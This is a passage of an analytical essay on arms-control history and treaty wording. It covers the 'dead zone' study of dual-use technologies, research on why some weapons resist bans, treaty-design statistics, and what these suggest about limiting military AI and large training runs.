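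### Which technologies states have managed to limit

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe studied arms control across 24 military technologies, dividing some by period to get 29 episodes. They rated each episode on two qualities. The first was how easily an observer could tell military from civilian uses, based on features such as size, production methods and the time needed to convert one to the other. The second was how widely armed forces and the civilian economy used the technology.

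If military and civilian uses look alike, a treaty needs closer inspection. If a technology is everywhere, inspectors who come to check one weapon may learn secrets about many other things. Vaynman and Volpe expected the combination to be fatal, and called it the "dead zone". Counting their published results by group gives this picture:

| Military and civilian uses | Breadth of use | Episodes | With an agreement | Examples |
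|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970 |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | 3 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology |

The history of rockets supports well the theory that arms limits are easier to agree on when military and civilian versions of a technology are easy to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles with extensive inspections, because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos and space rockets had become larger and visibly different, so the United States stopped demanding inspections and the two countries agreed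 on limits. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Victors imposed three of the agreements in the second row on defeated countries. Vaynman and Volpe also gave chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same ratings, with few military uses, many civilian ones, and difficulty telling the two kinds of use apart. Yet they put only biotechnology in the dead zone, on the grounds that chemical weapons had a narrow military role. Biological weapons had a narrow role too. If chemical technology belonged in the dead zone, the zone would include a ban with a large and active inspectorate.

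The study is relevant to wording because drafters can choose which part of a technology to limit. For chemical weapons, the Geneva Protocol banned only use in war, which an enemy would usually notice. This avoided much of the problem of telling peaceful chemistry from military chemistry.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and think controls on military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities, but accept that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. Their forecast is reasonable for an agreement that bans military AI but permits the same software for civilian use. It applies less well to a limit on all very large training runs, because inspectors would not have to tell military runs from civilian ones if both were illegal. The NPT's inspectors, similarly, do not have to tell peaceful nuclear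 explosives from bombs. Inspections could still expose company and military secrets, and countries would give up the civilian benefits of the banned runs. The study does not test such a limit, because it left out components such as microprocessors.

### Why some weapons resist limits

In a 2015 article, the law professor Sean Watts compared weapons that states had agreed to restrict with weapons they had not, and concluded that weapons tend to be harder to regulate if they are effective, new or already in wide use. Rebecca Crootof developed this into a longer list of conditions that favour a ban. Most concern the weapon or the politics around it, such as whether armies have another way to do the same job and whether the public finds the weapon horrifying. One concerns the wording of the ban, which is more likely to succeed if its scope is clear and narrow.

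A 1995 protocol on blinding lasers met many of these conditions. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but allows armies to use lasers to measure distance or disable sensors, even if this sometimes blinds someone by accident. Crootof argued that the protocol was a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons, which are likely to be far more useful and are much harder to define.

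An older agreement shows that neutral wording can do little to preserve a limit on weapons that governments find useful. In 1899 governments at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". Those words would surely have covered aeroplanes. But when the ban came up for renewal in 1907, aircraft looked more promising and major governments no longer wanted the limit. France, Germany and Russia were among the powers that did not sign.

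In a 2019 article on military AI, Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, described two ways a new system can disrupt an agreement. It can do so directly, by falling outside the agreement's categories, or indirectly, by changing the risks that states face or what they want. Better drafting can help with direct disruption, but it can do little if a government has changed its mind about the agreement.

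### The limits of counting treaties

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied how states design agreements, using a random sample of 234 from the United Nations' treaty collection that covered economics, the environment, human rights and security. Only about half had any formal procedure for settling disputes, which confirms that many treaties leave interpretation to the parties. She treats imprecise wording as one way to keep an agreement flexible, alongside escape clauses and limited duration. In a 2001 article she used the NPT as an example of limited duration. Some governments did not know how the treaty's burdens would be shared among countries, and a first term of 25 years let them find out before committing for longer.

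Her data describe what states wrote, not whether the wording still worked after the technology changed, and nobody seems to have reliably estimated that. There are too few arms treaties for a simple comparison. In a hypothetical group of six precise and six general treaties, suppose six remain effective after 30 years. If four of those six were precise, precision might look like an advantage. But even if wording made no difference, at least four of the six would be precise about 28 per cent of the time by chance.

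Drafters do not choose wording at random, and studying more treaties would not remove that problem. They tend to use numbers for things they can measure and general words where they disagree or cannot predict developments. General clauses may therefore be disputed more often because negotiators used them for harder problems. Treaties also end for reasons unrelated to their wording, such as a new government, a rival outside the agreement or a weapon that one side badly wants. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to pursue plans that the text clearly prohibited, so general wording did not cause the treaty's end.

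Comparing clauses within one treaty avoids some of these difficulties, since the parties and the politics are the same. The ABM Treaty's numerical limit on radars caused less trouble than its phrase about components "capable of substituting for" the listed ones. The wording may not explain all of this difference, because negotiators in 1972 could calculate the power of a radar but not of a device that nobody had yet designed.
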